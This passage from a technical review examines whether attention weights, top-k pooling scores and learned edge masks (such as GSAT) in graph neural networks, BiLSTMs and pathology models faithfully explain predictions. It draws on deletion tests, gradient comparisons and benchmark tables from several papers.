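| Task | Average length in words | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
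| Tweets that report a side effect | 20 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Negative film reviews | 179 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Discharge summaries of diabetes patients | 1,858 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Baseball posts (as opposed to hockey) | 115 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Questions that require two facts from a story | 67 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Across Jain and Wallace's tasks, the agreement between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.50 to 0.79 for the encoder that kept words separate. They concluded that attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations, particularly with complex encoders.

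Part of the gap between the encoders follows from how they computed the gradients. They treated the attention weights as constants, so the gradient of the score for word $t$ is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

If the encoder processes each word separately, only the term with $s = t$ remains. The gradient is then the attention weight times another factor, so gradients and attention weights agree to some extent by construction. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ also affects the output through all the other words' vectors, so $\alpha_t$ is one of many coefficients in the sum.

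The deletion scores don't have this problem, because the model recomputes its weights for the shortened text. Their agreement with attention was also higher when words were kept separate, by about 0.375 on average. So mixing before the attention layer seems to weaken the link between a word's weight and its importance, and message passing mixes nodes in a similar way.

### Gradients as a yardstick

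A low correlation with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are themselves a good measure of importance. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor deletion scores are enough to interpret a network, but defend them as measures with a known meaning. For the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$", when both inputs are true, both measures give each input a score of zero, even though the two inputs fully determine the output. Attention weights of one half each would disagree with both measures but would arguably explain the output better.

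Gradients and deletion scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25. This doesn't show that gradients and deletion scores are right, because both measure roughly what happens when one word changes and the rest stay the same, so they can miss the same effects.

Kendall's τ is also a harsh measure for long texts because it counts every pair of words equally. A discharge summary of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million pairs, and if most words have weights close to zero, most pairs compare two words that hardly matter. Two methods could pick the same top ten words and still get a low τ, or pick different ones and get a high τ. So τ is a poor measure of agreement on the top-ranked words, which are the ones users read.

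### Changing the weights after training

In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the learned ones but gave almost the same output.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that a model scored as having a 0.01 probability of being positive. The learned weights highlighted "waste", as in "what a waste of time". An alternative set of weights highlighted "was", and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found that such alternatives very often exist, and argued that readers therefore can't assume the highlighted word is responsible for the prediction.

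There are two reasons to read this result cautiously. First, in a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" can contain the information that "waste" appears nearby, so it doesn't necessarily represent only the word "was", and the model may still depend on "waste" when all the attention is elsewhere. Second, the output is close to zero, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A fall in the score from −4.6 to −5.6 changes the probability from 0.010 to 0.004, so a median change of 0.006 could correspond to a fairly large change in the score.

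Critics replied later in 2019, and as Shin and colleagues recount, they considered the setting unfair and maintained that attention could still be an effective explanation. Jain and Wallace had picked alternative weights for one text at a time, with the rest of the network frozen. No trained model had to produce those weights. The critics proposed four checks:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, it doesn't need attention for the task, and the weights have little to explain.
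2. Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Put the learned weights into a simpler model that can't mix words. If they help it, they contain real information about which words matter.
4. Train an entire second model to make the same predictions with weights that are as different as possible.

The fourth check sometimes succeeded, so a trained network can produce the same predictions with different attention. But the alternative weights did poorly in the simpler model of the third check. The critics concluded that the earlier results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and that the answer depends on what "explanation" means. A single alternative refutes the claim that attention gives the only possible account of a prediction, but it is irrelevant to whether attention shows how this particular network used its input.

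How closely the weights track what the model depends on also varies with the task. When a model answers questions about an article, the same word may get a high weight for one question and a low one for the next. When a model classifies a film review, there is no question, so each word's score depends only on its own vector, and attention scales that vector up or down. The final layer can partly achieve the same effect by responding weakly to uninformative vectors, so the learned weights may not be needed. Classifying a whole brain graph with an attention readout is more like classifying a film review than answering questions about an article.

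### Graph attention as a baseline

Graph research has mostly used attention weights as a baseline for comparison with other explanation methods. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) tested them on artificial graphs where the correct explanation is known. One dataset, BA-Shapes, attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and adds some random edges. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. The correct explanation consists of the edges of the house.

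Ying and colleagues scored each edge by its average attention weight across all layers of a GAT. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives, attention and a gradient method, by 17.1% on average. The largest margin was 43.0%, on Tree-Grid, a dataset in which the pattern to find is a three-by-three grid attached to a tree.

They offer two reasons why attention performs poorly. First, a GAT layer computes one weight per edge, regardless of which node's prediction is being explained. An edge may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's, but it gets the same score for both. Second, it is unclear which layer's weight to use, because in a graph with cycles a node's direct neighbour can also be two steps away by another route. Both problems arise in converting weights into scores, so they would remain even if every weight described its own layer perfectly.

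The comparison has weaknesses of its own. GNNExplainer explained one network, and the attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, which may have solved the task differently or less well. BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid also have no node features. If all the nodes start with the same placeholder value, every neighbour gets the same attention score, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector again. A GAT can't tell any two nodes apart in that situation, and its weights merely count neighbours. (Shin and colleagues gave each node its number of neighbours as a feature when they used BA-Shapes, and their GATs reached about 95% accuracy.)

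In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues ran a broader test on molecules. Their networks had to detect chemical groups, such as a benzene ring or the combination of fluoride and a carbonyl group, so the task determined which atoms an attribution method should identify. To keep the networks from using shortcuts, they made every combination of present and absent groups equally common in the datasets. They then compared several attribution methods across four types of GNN, with random scores as a control.

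Attention "performed poorly", in the paper's words. The most accurate methods were integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies each node's final representation by the weights of the output layer. If the network sums the node representations and applies a linear output layer, CAM gives each node's exact contribution to the score. It therefore includes the size and sign of the representation, which attention weights leave out. Most attribution methods also did worse on GATs than on the other networks, so the GAT architecture may partly explain the poor result for attention.

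The way Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues turned edge weights into node scores probably hurt the results too. They averaged the weights over the layers, then gave half of each edge's weight to the node at either end. The weights on the edges into a node sum to 1, so every node gets one half from those edges whatever the network has learned. The rest of its score comes from the edges out to its neighbours, and this part grows with the number of neighbours. For example, if an atom is bonded to four others that have no other bonds, the central atom always scores 2.5 and the outer ones average 0.625, ignoring links from atoms to themselves. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one conversion and that another might do better.

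Tests with a known answer also have a limit that applies to every method, because the task defines the answer and the network may not use all of it. If a network recognises a house from two of its edges, a faithful explanation will leave out the others and score lower. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attributions became less accurate late in training, even when the networks' predictions on new molecules didn't get worse.

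### Following each weight to the prediction

Shin and colleagues tested whether averaging over layers was the cause. To compute an edge's path score, they multiply its weight by the later weights on each route to the prediction, then add up the products, as in the example of nodes 40 and 27. The routes form a computation tree with the target node at its root. An edge close to the root usually occurs several times in the tree, while a distant one may occur only once.

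In a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ for a prediction about node $v$ is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vi}\; a_{ij}^{(m)}$$

where $A^{(m)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $m$ and $a_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the edge's own entry in it. The product in brackets adds up all the routes from node $i$ to node $v$ through the remaining layers. For the last layer there is nothing left to multiply, so the bracket is 1 if $i$ is the target node and 0 otherwise. The method requires no training and no settings. For 400 predictions on BA-Shapes, the fastest version took 0.48 seconds and GNNExplainer took 250.

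Shin and colleagues tested faithfulness on four citation networks and three networks of links between web pages, all real datasets. For 100 nodes in each network, they took each edge that could influence the node's prediction, set that edge's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) to zero, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They preferred this to deleting the edge because deletion can produce graphs unlike those in the training data.

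| Network | Correlation with the fall in probability, path scores | Correlation with the fall in probability, averages over layers |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.37 |
| GATv2 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The improvement for GATs is large, and both columns use the same trained networks and weights. But the high correlations are due in large part to a few influential edges. On the largest citation network, the correlation for a two-layer GAT was 0.78, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effects, was only 0.26. Path scores identified the edges with large effects on that network but ranked the rest poorly.

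The results for GATv2 are much weaker, although GATv2 can express more patterns of attention. Shin and colleagues suggest that GAT's weights are easier to predict from because each head ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. Their test may also treat the two networks differently. It sets an edge's score to zero, which the softmax turns into $\exp(0) = 1$ before dividing by the total, so the edge still has some weight. If three neighbours have scores of −2, −3 and −3, setting the first score to zero raises that neighbour's weight from 0.58 to 0.91, which strengthens an edge the test was meant to weaken. This effect is limited in a GAT, which multiplies negative scores by 0.2, so they tend to lie close to zero. GATv2 doesn't shrink its negative scores this way, so some of its low correlations could come from the test.

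For GATv2, path scores did better at the coarser task of identifying which edges change the predicted class when reduced. AUROC is the probability that such an edge scores higher than one that doesn't change the class, and guessing gives 0.5. The path scores' AUROC ranged from 0.64 to nearly 1 across the datasets and exceeded 0.89 on all four citation networks.

Shin and colleagues also compared the scores with known correct explanations on two datasets, BA-Shapes and Infection. In Infection, a few nodes in a random graph are infected, and the network must predict how many steps each other node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path between the two nodes. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the correct edges in three-layer networks.

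| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path scores | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Average over layers | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GNNExplainer beats attention weights averaged over layers in all four columns, as it did in the original comparison by Ying and colleagues, but the same weights combined into path scores beat GNNExplainer in all four. An accurate network doesn't necessarily have informative weights. On Infection, GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the GAT, but its averaged weights were no better than guessing.

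### Several heads and whole graphs

Those experiments used a single attention head, but many networks in practice have several. When Shin and colleagues averaged the heads' weights before computing path scores, two-layer GATs did about as well with eight heads as with one. In three-layer GATs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on one citation network, from 0.87 to 0.66 on another and from 0.85 to 0.60 on a third. They suggest that some of the extra heads aren't useful and that the network learns not to use them. An average over heads would still count those heads' weights equally with the rest.

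They also picked one of four heads in each layer and computed the path scores from those heads alone. The choice of heads barely changed the correlations, which had a standard deviation of 0.0003 or less. In these networks the heads apparently learned nearly the same weights. There is then no need to reconcile them, but they may have learned very little, because heads that give all neighbours roughly equal weights would also be interchangeable.

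Classifying scans requires one more step, because the prediction is about the whole graph. If the network sums the nodes' final representations, one can sum an edge's path scores over all the nodes in the same way. On MUTAG, the collection of molecules, the summed scores predicted which edges would change the classification with an AUROC of 0.87. The average over layers got 0.47, slightly worse than random scores. On a second dataset, of contacts between people in a hospital, the gap was small, at 0.60 against 0.57. A brain classifier with an attention readout would also need the readout weights as a final factor in each product, and the calculation would still leave out the layers after the readout.

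### Ventricles with high attention

Shuva, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added up attention weights directly in *Predicting Cognitive Profiles from Structural MRI using Spatial Graph Representation Learning*. They trained a network on the brain scans of about 2,400 children to predict four cognitive scores: flexibility, inhibitory control, working memory and processing speed. Each brain graph has 101 regions, with volume, surface area and thickness as features. They joined every region to its three nearest regions in a standard brain, so all the children's graphs have the same edges.

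They compared integrated gradients with each region's "hub score", the total attention the region receives from itself and its neighbours in the first attention layer. The inferior lateral ventricles and the fourth ventricle, which are fluid-filled cavities, had hub scores among the highest, but integrated gradients gave them very little importance for any of the four cognitive scores. It gave more importance to regions with only moderate hub scores, such as the cerebellar cortex, whose volume ranked first for working memory.

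Shuva and colleagues attribute this to the ventricles' position near the middle of the brain. The ventricles are close to many other regions, so the network can use them to pass information between regions that are far apart. Central regions would tend to have higher hub scores even if the network had learned nothing. Suppose every region divides its attention equally among itself and its neighbours. A region with eight neighbours, each of which divides its attention among five regions, gets 8/5 from them and 1/9 from itself, or 1.71 in total. A region with three such neighbours gets 3/5 and 1/4, or 0.85. The first region's score is twice as high only because it has more neighbours.

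The idea that the ventricles pass on information from other regions also fits the second layer better than the first. A ventricle's first-layer message contains only its own measurements and a learned code that identifies the region. Information from other regions can reach the ventricle in the first layer and leave in the second, but the comparison used first-layer weights. Neighbouring regions may instead attend to the identifying code. The code is the same for every child, so it can't distinguish one child from another, and a high weight on it could be as uninformative as BERT's high weights on the separator.

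Integrated gradients is also a biased measure here. The ventricles have no surface area or thickness, so those two features are set to zero, which is also the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline gets a contribution of exactly zero, so the ventricles can score on only one feature, while cortical regions can score on three. The cerebellar cortex has the same disadvantage and still came first, so the disadvantage doesn't rule out a high rank.

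A region's size also affects its score. Shuva and colleagues standardised each type of measurement over all regions together, so the baseline corresponds to a region of average size. A very large region is far from that baseline in every child, and integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by that distance. Shuva and colleagues acknowledge that this scaling partly explains the high ranking of the superior frontal gyrus, a large region. A region can therefore score highly because it is large, even if differences in it between children hardly affect the prediction.

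The comparison relies on scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient or a deletion test. Replacing a ventricle's volume with the average across children would show whether the network depends on the ventricle itself, and cutting its edges would show whether the network depends on it as a link between other regions.

Other results in the paper suggest that both effects might be small. When Shuva and colleagues rewired the graph at random, the share of the variation in working memory that the network could predict fell only from 0.41 to 0.39, a drop smaller than the typical variation between test sets. Since the network did almost as well with random neighbours, it probably doesn't depend much on how a region divides its attention among the real ones. A linear model that used only facts such as age and parental education, with no brain measurements, already reached 0.33.

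### How much of the failure comes from aggregation

For GATs, the evidence suggests that weak correlations come mostly from how the attention weights are aggregated. Shin and colleagues tested a variant of their method that adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge occurs in the computation tree but doesn't multiply weights along the path. On a two-layer GAT for the Cora citation network, the correlation was 0.18 for the average over layers, 0.77 for this variant and 0.85 for the full method. Most of the gain came from ignoring weights that can't affect the prediction and counting each edge as often as it occurs. In a three-layer GAT on another citation network, the correlations were 0.06, 0.42 and 0.85, so the multiplication becomes more important as layers are added.

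These figures don't show how much the learned weights contribute to the correlation. Path scores favour edges near the target node whatever the weights are. If every node in a two-layer network divides its attention equally among four nodes, an edge into the target scores $0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.31$, while an edge one step further out scores $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.06$. Nearby edges usually do have more influence, so even equal weights could produce a high correlation. The random scores that Shin and colleagues used as a control ignore distance, so they can't rule out this explanation. Computing the path scores again with equal weights, the first check from the language debate, would show how much worse they do without the learned weights.

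BA-Shapes has the same weakness, because the edges nearest to a node in a house mostly belong to the house. The Infection results are more convincing because several edges are usually equally far from the target, only some of them lead to the infected node, and the GAT's path scores separated them almost perfectly. Distance alone could hardly do that, so the learned weights here seem to contain information that averaging over layers partly hides.

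GATv2 is harder to judge. Better aggregation also reduced the mismatch there, but most of it remained on the real datasets. The remaining mismatch could come from the weights themselves, from a test that is meant to weaken an edge but sometimes strengthens it, or from the size and sign of the messages, which path scores leave out.

The share is unknown for brain graphs. Shuva and colleagues' hub scores depend so heavily on the graph's wiring that their disagreement with integrated gradients is weak evidence about the attention weights. A list of regions based on summed or averaged attention should at least differ from the list that equal weights would produce on the same graph, and checking this requires no retraining.

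## Whether pooling scores pick out what the model uses

Top-k pooling has one clear advantage over attention weights, which is that later layers never receive the representation of a dropped node, whereas a node with a tiny attention weight can still affect them. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that if the pooling layer acts directly on the input, the network computes its output only from the nodes it keeps. A dropped node can then affect the output only by influencing which nodes are kept, since with a higher score it would have replaced one of them.

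Even this guarantee covers only the dropped nodes. Later layers may ignore half of the nodes that pooling keeps, so keeping a node doesn't show that the model uses it.

### What a dropped node can still do

Most brain networks pool after at least one round of message passing, which weakens the guarantee. Take three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, with the values 0, 6 and 0, and let each node average its own value with its neighbours'. A and C both become 3, and B becomes 2. A layer that keeps the two highest values drops B, although everything that A and C now hold came from B. If the inputs are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the average of the two survivors is

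$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{b+c}{2}\Big) = \frac{a}{4} + \frac{b}{2} + \frac{c}{4}$$

As long as the selection stays the same, the output depends twice as much on the dropped node as on either survivor.

Leaks of this kind are hard to avoid in brain graphs. With 90 regions and 400 edges, as in the schizophrenia study, the average region has about nine neighbours. If a layer kept a random half of the regions, there would be a 99.9% chance that a dropped region with nine neighbours had passed its signal to at least one region that was kept.

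Real selections aren't random, which reduces the leak somewhat. Knyazev and colleagues saw that nearby nodes usually got similar scores, so the layer kept or dropped whole neighbourhoods. After one round of message passing, a node in the middle of a dropped neighbourhood has passed its information only to nodes that are also dropped. But the similarity also makes the scores less specific. They write that in deeper layers a node's importance stands for the importance of its entire neighbourhood, which makes attention less interpretable. Yan and colleagues' depression graphs are fully connected, so each node's neighbourhood is the whole brain.

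A deletion test of pooling scores should therefore change a region's raw input and rerun the whole network, because deleting representations at the pooling layer would show no effect for any dropped region, whatever the network had learned from it.

### Pooling on tasks with known relevant nodes

Knyazev and colleagues built tasks where they knew which nodes matter. In one, the network counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones. In another, it counts triangles. In a third, it recognises handwritten digits from graphs of up to 75 small image regions, where the relevant nodes are the ones that aren't blank. The table gives the AUROC for ranking relevant nodes above the others, and includes the standard deviation over repeated training runs where it was sizeable. All rows use the strongest type of network they tested.

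| Source of the scores | Green nodes | Triangles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k pooling, trained on the prediction loss | 0.79 ± 0.20 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.37 |
| Top-k pooling, also trained on the correct scores | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Deleting one node at a time from a network without such pooling | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |

The first row is for layers trained the usual way. On the digits, their average AUROC is about chance, and the large spread means that some runs ranked the digit's strokes near the top while others ranked the blank background there. Yet these networks classified 92.9% of clean test digits correctly, though accuracy fell to about 68% on the noisy images, which the AUROC also covers. Leakage is a likely reason they could classify clean digits well despite these rankings, because pooling came after message passing on this task, so background nodes next to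 a stroke already contained information about it.

The deletion scores in the last row show that the relevant nodes were easy to find on the colour task. They identified these nodes almost perfectly, while the learned pooling scores often missed them. But the deletion scores come from a different, ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the pooling scores were faithful.

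The results depended heavily on the random values at the start of training. On the colour task, the best projection vector is (0, 1, 0), which responds only to green. Knyazev and colleagues trained 100 networks from random starting vectors, and those that started close to the best vector did well. Without supervision of the scores, they never saw a network recover from a bad start. They explain this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The training signal that reaches a node's features is multiplied by the node's current weight, so the rest of the network learns to work with whichever nodes the layer happened to give the most weight at first.

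A random starting vector is less likely to point near the best direction when representations are longer. The chance that it points within 60 degrees of that direction is 25% with three entries but about 2% with 16. When Knyazev and colleagues gave the layer longer inputs, most AUROCs were between 0.6 and 0.8, and at that level pooling made little difference to accuracy or reduced it.

Researchers can partly guard against this by training several times. Yang and colleagues, for instance, required a region to rank in the top 50 of 200 in more than five of ten runs. If the rankings were random, about four regions would still pass on each list. Repeating the training also can't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as a preference for regions with many neighbours.

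In these experiments, networks tested on graphs several times larger than the training graphs, or with unfamiliar colours, did well only if their pooling scores were nearly perfect. Accuracy dropped noticeably even at an AUROC of 0.99. High accuracy on such graphs is therefore decent evidence that the scores are right. Brain studies usually lack this evidence, because every graph built from the same atlas has the same number of regions.

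Knyazev and colleagues also found a way to train better scores without labels for which nodes matter. They first trained a network without attention pooling, deleted each node in turn, and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then trained a second network both to predict well and to match its pooling scores to those changes. The AUROC rose to 1.00 for green nodes, 0.88 for triangles and 0.97 for digits, using a variant that keeps every node scoring above a threshold instead of a fixed share of nodes. Scores trained this way have a clearer meaning than ordinary pooling scores, but they approximate the first network's sensitivity to deletion, and the second network may work differently.

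### Random pooling with no loss of accuracy

Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, asked whether GNNs need learned pooling. They studied layers that merge nodes into clusters. In one popular design, DiffPool, a small GNN learns how much of each node goes into each cluster. Mesquita and colleagues replaced these learned shares with random numbers, fixed before training, and trained each version 20 times.

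| Dataset | DiffPool, learned | DiffPool, random | Memory network, learned | Memory network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds tested against lung cancer | 76.9% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 89.6% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

A second design, the memory network, assigns nodes to clusters by their similarity to learned reference vectors. Averaging all the nodes after three rounds of message passing gave 79.7% and 95.2%, so these datasets didn't require any clusters.

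Mesquita and colleagues trace this to the layers before the pooling. After a few rounds of message passing, the nodes of a graph had such similar representations that it hardly mattered how the network grouped them. When the researchers cut the message passing before the first pooling layer to a single round, DiffPool's accuracy on the digits fell to 66.6% with learned clusters and 66.4% with random ones, so its earlier accuracy had evidently depended mostly on the message passing.

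If pooling can be random without reducing accuracy, a network's accuracy is not evidence that its pooling scores reflect the reasons for its predictions. The experiment doesn't show that a trained network makes no use of its scores, because the random versions were trained with random clusters from the start. It also tested only clustering, which merges every node into the summary. Random top-k pooling would discard nodes and might reduce accuracy more. The result may not hold everywhere, since *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning*, a 2023 survey, cites a later study in which the usefulness of pooling depended on the dataset.

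Wang and colleagues found that their brain classifier's accuracy fell by about four percentage points when they removed its layer of node coefficients. A similar control, replacing the learned coefficients with fixed random ones, would show how much of that drop was due to losing the particular values learned.

Similar representations cause an extra problem for BrainGNN, which standardises its scores within each scan. Projections of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 get the same scores as projections of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The top and bottom regions can therefore have very different scores even when their representations barely differ along the direction the layer uses.

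### Deleting patches from tissue slides

Pathology researchers have run larger deletion tests on a closely related attention layer. Their models cut a microscope slide into patches, often more than 10,000, and a pretrained network turns each patch into a vector. The attention layer then averages the vectors with softmax weights, as Yang and colleagues' readout does with brain regions. In the basic version, the patches exchange no messages before this layer, so leakage can't distort the results. Pathologists view the weights as heatmaps. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the validity of these heatmaps "has barely been investigated".

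In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) removed patches from correctly classified slides, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for the basic model. A lower area means the probability fell sooner, so the ranking was more faithful.

| Task | Random order | Attention | Each patch scored alone | LRP |
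|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding metastases in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Telling two lung cancers apart | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Detecting HPV infection in tumours | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Detecting a TP53 gene mutation | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention clearly beat random order on three tasks and barely beat it on HPV, but it came last of the three real methods on all four. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed, while treating the attention weights as constants. If the output layer is linear, LRP gives each patch its attention weight times its vector's support for the class, $a_i\,(r^\top h_i)$. So the gap between the two columns probably comes largely from the factor $r^\top h_i$, which attention weights leave out.

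The sign of that factor seems to matter a great deal. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used sets of handwritten digits that a model had to sort by whether they contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. It measured how well different scores picked out the digits that supported the correct answer, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Attention got 0.87, running the model on each digit alone got 0.88, and random weights got 0.31. When the scores also had to pick out the digits that counted against the answer, attention fell to 0.53, while running the model on each digit alone stayed at 0.88.

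Chraki and colleagues treated a low weight as the sign of opposing evidence. Since 0.53 is an average over supporting and opposing digits, the figure for opposing digits alone must be about 0.19, compared with about 0.32 for random weights. The opposing digits evidently tended to get high weights too. In this task, then, the attention weights were a good guide to which digits mattered, but not to whether those digits were supporting or opposing evidence.

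If a highly weighted patch is evidence against the predicted class, removing it raises the model's confidence, so attention scores worse on a deletion curve even though the model used the patch. Chraki and colleagues found that a standard model's confidence didn't fall steadily as they removed its top patches, which opposing evidence could explain. For a list of brain regions, a fairer deletion test of the weights would record the size of the change in confidence regardless of direction.

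### When several sets of patches are enough

In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) tested sufficiency and necessity separately, with nine types of model on nine datasets. Keeping only the patches with the highest attention lowered the macro-F1 score by 0.078 on average, while removing those patches lowered it by just 0.033. Li and Su conclude that the patches attention selects are neither sufficient nor necessary.

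The result on necessity is weaker evidence about attention than they suggest. On a set of breast tissue slides, they searched for groups of eight patches that preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. About 73% of the slides had at least two non-overlapping groups of this kind. Removing one group then changes little because another is still sufficient, as with the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$", so even the top patches in a perfect ranking would look unnecessary.

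Redundancy doesn't explain why the patches with the highest attention were not sufficient to preserve the prediction. On the same slides, keeping only the eight highest-attention patches lowered the predicted probability by 0.077, compared with 0.176 for eight random patches and 0.018 for the groups found by the search. The attention ranking was therefore much better than chance, but the model could have made nearly its original prediction from eight better-chosen patches.

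### Patches that exchange information first

Some pathology models are more like GNNs because they let patches exchange information before the summary. TransMIL, for example, does this through layers of self-attention. Chraki and colleagues report that TransMIL classified slides for metastases slightly better than the basic model, with an AUROC of 0.999 compared with 0.987. But when they compared attention with the tumour areas, the basic model's weights scored 0.93 on the precision-recall measure and TransMIL's only 0.28. A model can evidently detect a tumour almost perfectly even when its attention locates it poorly.

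The deletion tests are less one-sided. In Hense and colleagues' experiments, attention did much worse for TransMIL than for the basic model on the task of telling two lung cancers apart, with areas of 0.91 and 0.70, respectively. On the other three tasks, the two models' areas were within 0.02 of each other. TransMIL's scores also combine attention from several layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

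## Masks trained to serve as explanations

Attention weights and pooling scores are usually by-products of prediction, and nothing in training requires them to explain it. In some networks, though, an extractor gives each edge or node a value between 0 and 1. These values form a mask, and a classifier has to make its prediction from the masked graph. This is probably the strongest answer to Chan and colleagues' objection, because if an edge never reaches the classifier, it doesn't matter how many nonlinear layers the classifier has.

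### How GSAT works

A prominent network of this kind is graph stochastic attention (GSAT), which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each training step runs as follows.

1. A GNN processes the whole graph and computes a representation for every node.
2. For each edge $e$, a small neural network combines the representations of its two nodes and outputs a probability $p_e$.
3. GSAT keeps the edge with probability $p_e$ and drops it otherwise. (It uses a smooth approximation of this random choice, because a strict one has no gradient.)
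4. The same GNN processes what is left of the graph and predicts the label.
5. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the prediction loss plus a penalty on the probabilities.

The random dropping makes $p_e$ different from an ordinary attention weight. Later layers can amplify a message that an attention layer has shrunk, but they can't restore an edge that GSAT has dropped. If the prediction depends on an edge, dropping it risks a wrong answer, so the prediction loss pushes that edge's $p_e$ towards 1.

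The penalty pulls the other way:

$$\sum_{e} \Big[\, p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1 - p_e)\log\frac{1 - p_e}{1 - r} \,\Big]$$

The researcher chooses the constant $r$, which is 0.7 by default. The penalty on an edge is then 0 at $p_e = 0.7$, 0.36 at $p_e = 1$ and 1.20 at $p_e = 0$. An edge that makes no difference to the prediction therefore moves towards 0.7 rather than 0, and the explanation consists of the edges close to 1. Someone used to attention weights could mistake 0.7 for a high score. Miao and colleagues deliberately avoid pushing the mask to select only a few edges. They found that values of $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, while values near 0 often gave worse or less stable explanations.

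*i-WiViG* (2025), a paper on interpretable image networks, explains that after training, GSAT uses each edge's probability as its weight. An edge with probability 0.7 therefore still delivers 70% of its message. The mask also covers only edges, so every node's features still reach the classifier. In practice, the classifier isn't restricted to the highlighted subgraph, although GSAT is designed to make it depend mainly on that subgraph.

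### The information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues derived the penalty from a principle called the information bottleneck, which is to keep what is informative about the answer and as little else as possible. If $G$ is the graph, $G_S$ the selected subgraph and $Y$ the label, the goal is to maximise

$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The constant $\beta$ sets how much each bit that the subgraph carries about the graph counts against the subgraph. Neither mutual information term is practical to compute exactly, so GSAT replaces the first with the ordinary prediction loss and uses the penalty as an upper bound on the second.

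Other networks apply the same principle differently. Yu and colleagues' IB-subgraph (2021) selects a subgraph without any randomness. Miao and colleagues say this tends to favour small subgraphs. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* adds learned prototypes, which are typical patterns that the network compares with the selected subgraph. BrainIB applies the principle to psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans and selects connections between brain regions.

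Miao and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem. Suppose every graph contains a pattern $G^*$ that determines the label through an invertible function, apart from noise unrelated to the graph. Then, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, selecting $G^*$ maximises the objective. The proof rewrites the objective as

$$(1-\beta)\, I(Y; G) - (1-\beta)\, I(G; Y \mid G_S) - \beta\, I(G; G_S \mid Y)$$

The selection doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once $G_S$ is known, and the third is zero if the label reveals which subgraph was selected. Neither of these two terms can be negative, so a selection that makes both zero is the best possible.

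The assumptions are strong. "Invertible" means that the pattern determines the label and the label also determines the pattern. This condition fails if either of two chemical groups can make a molecule toxic, and it would fail for a disorder that affects different connections in different patients.

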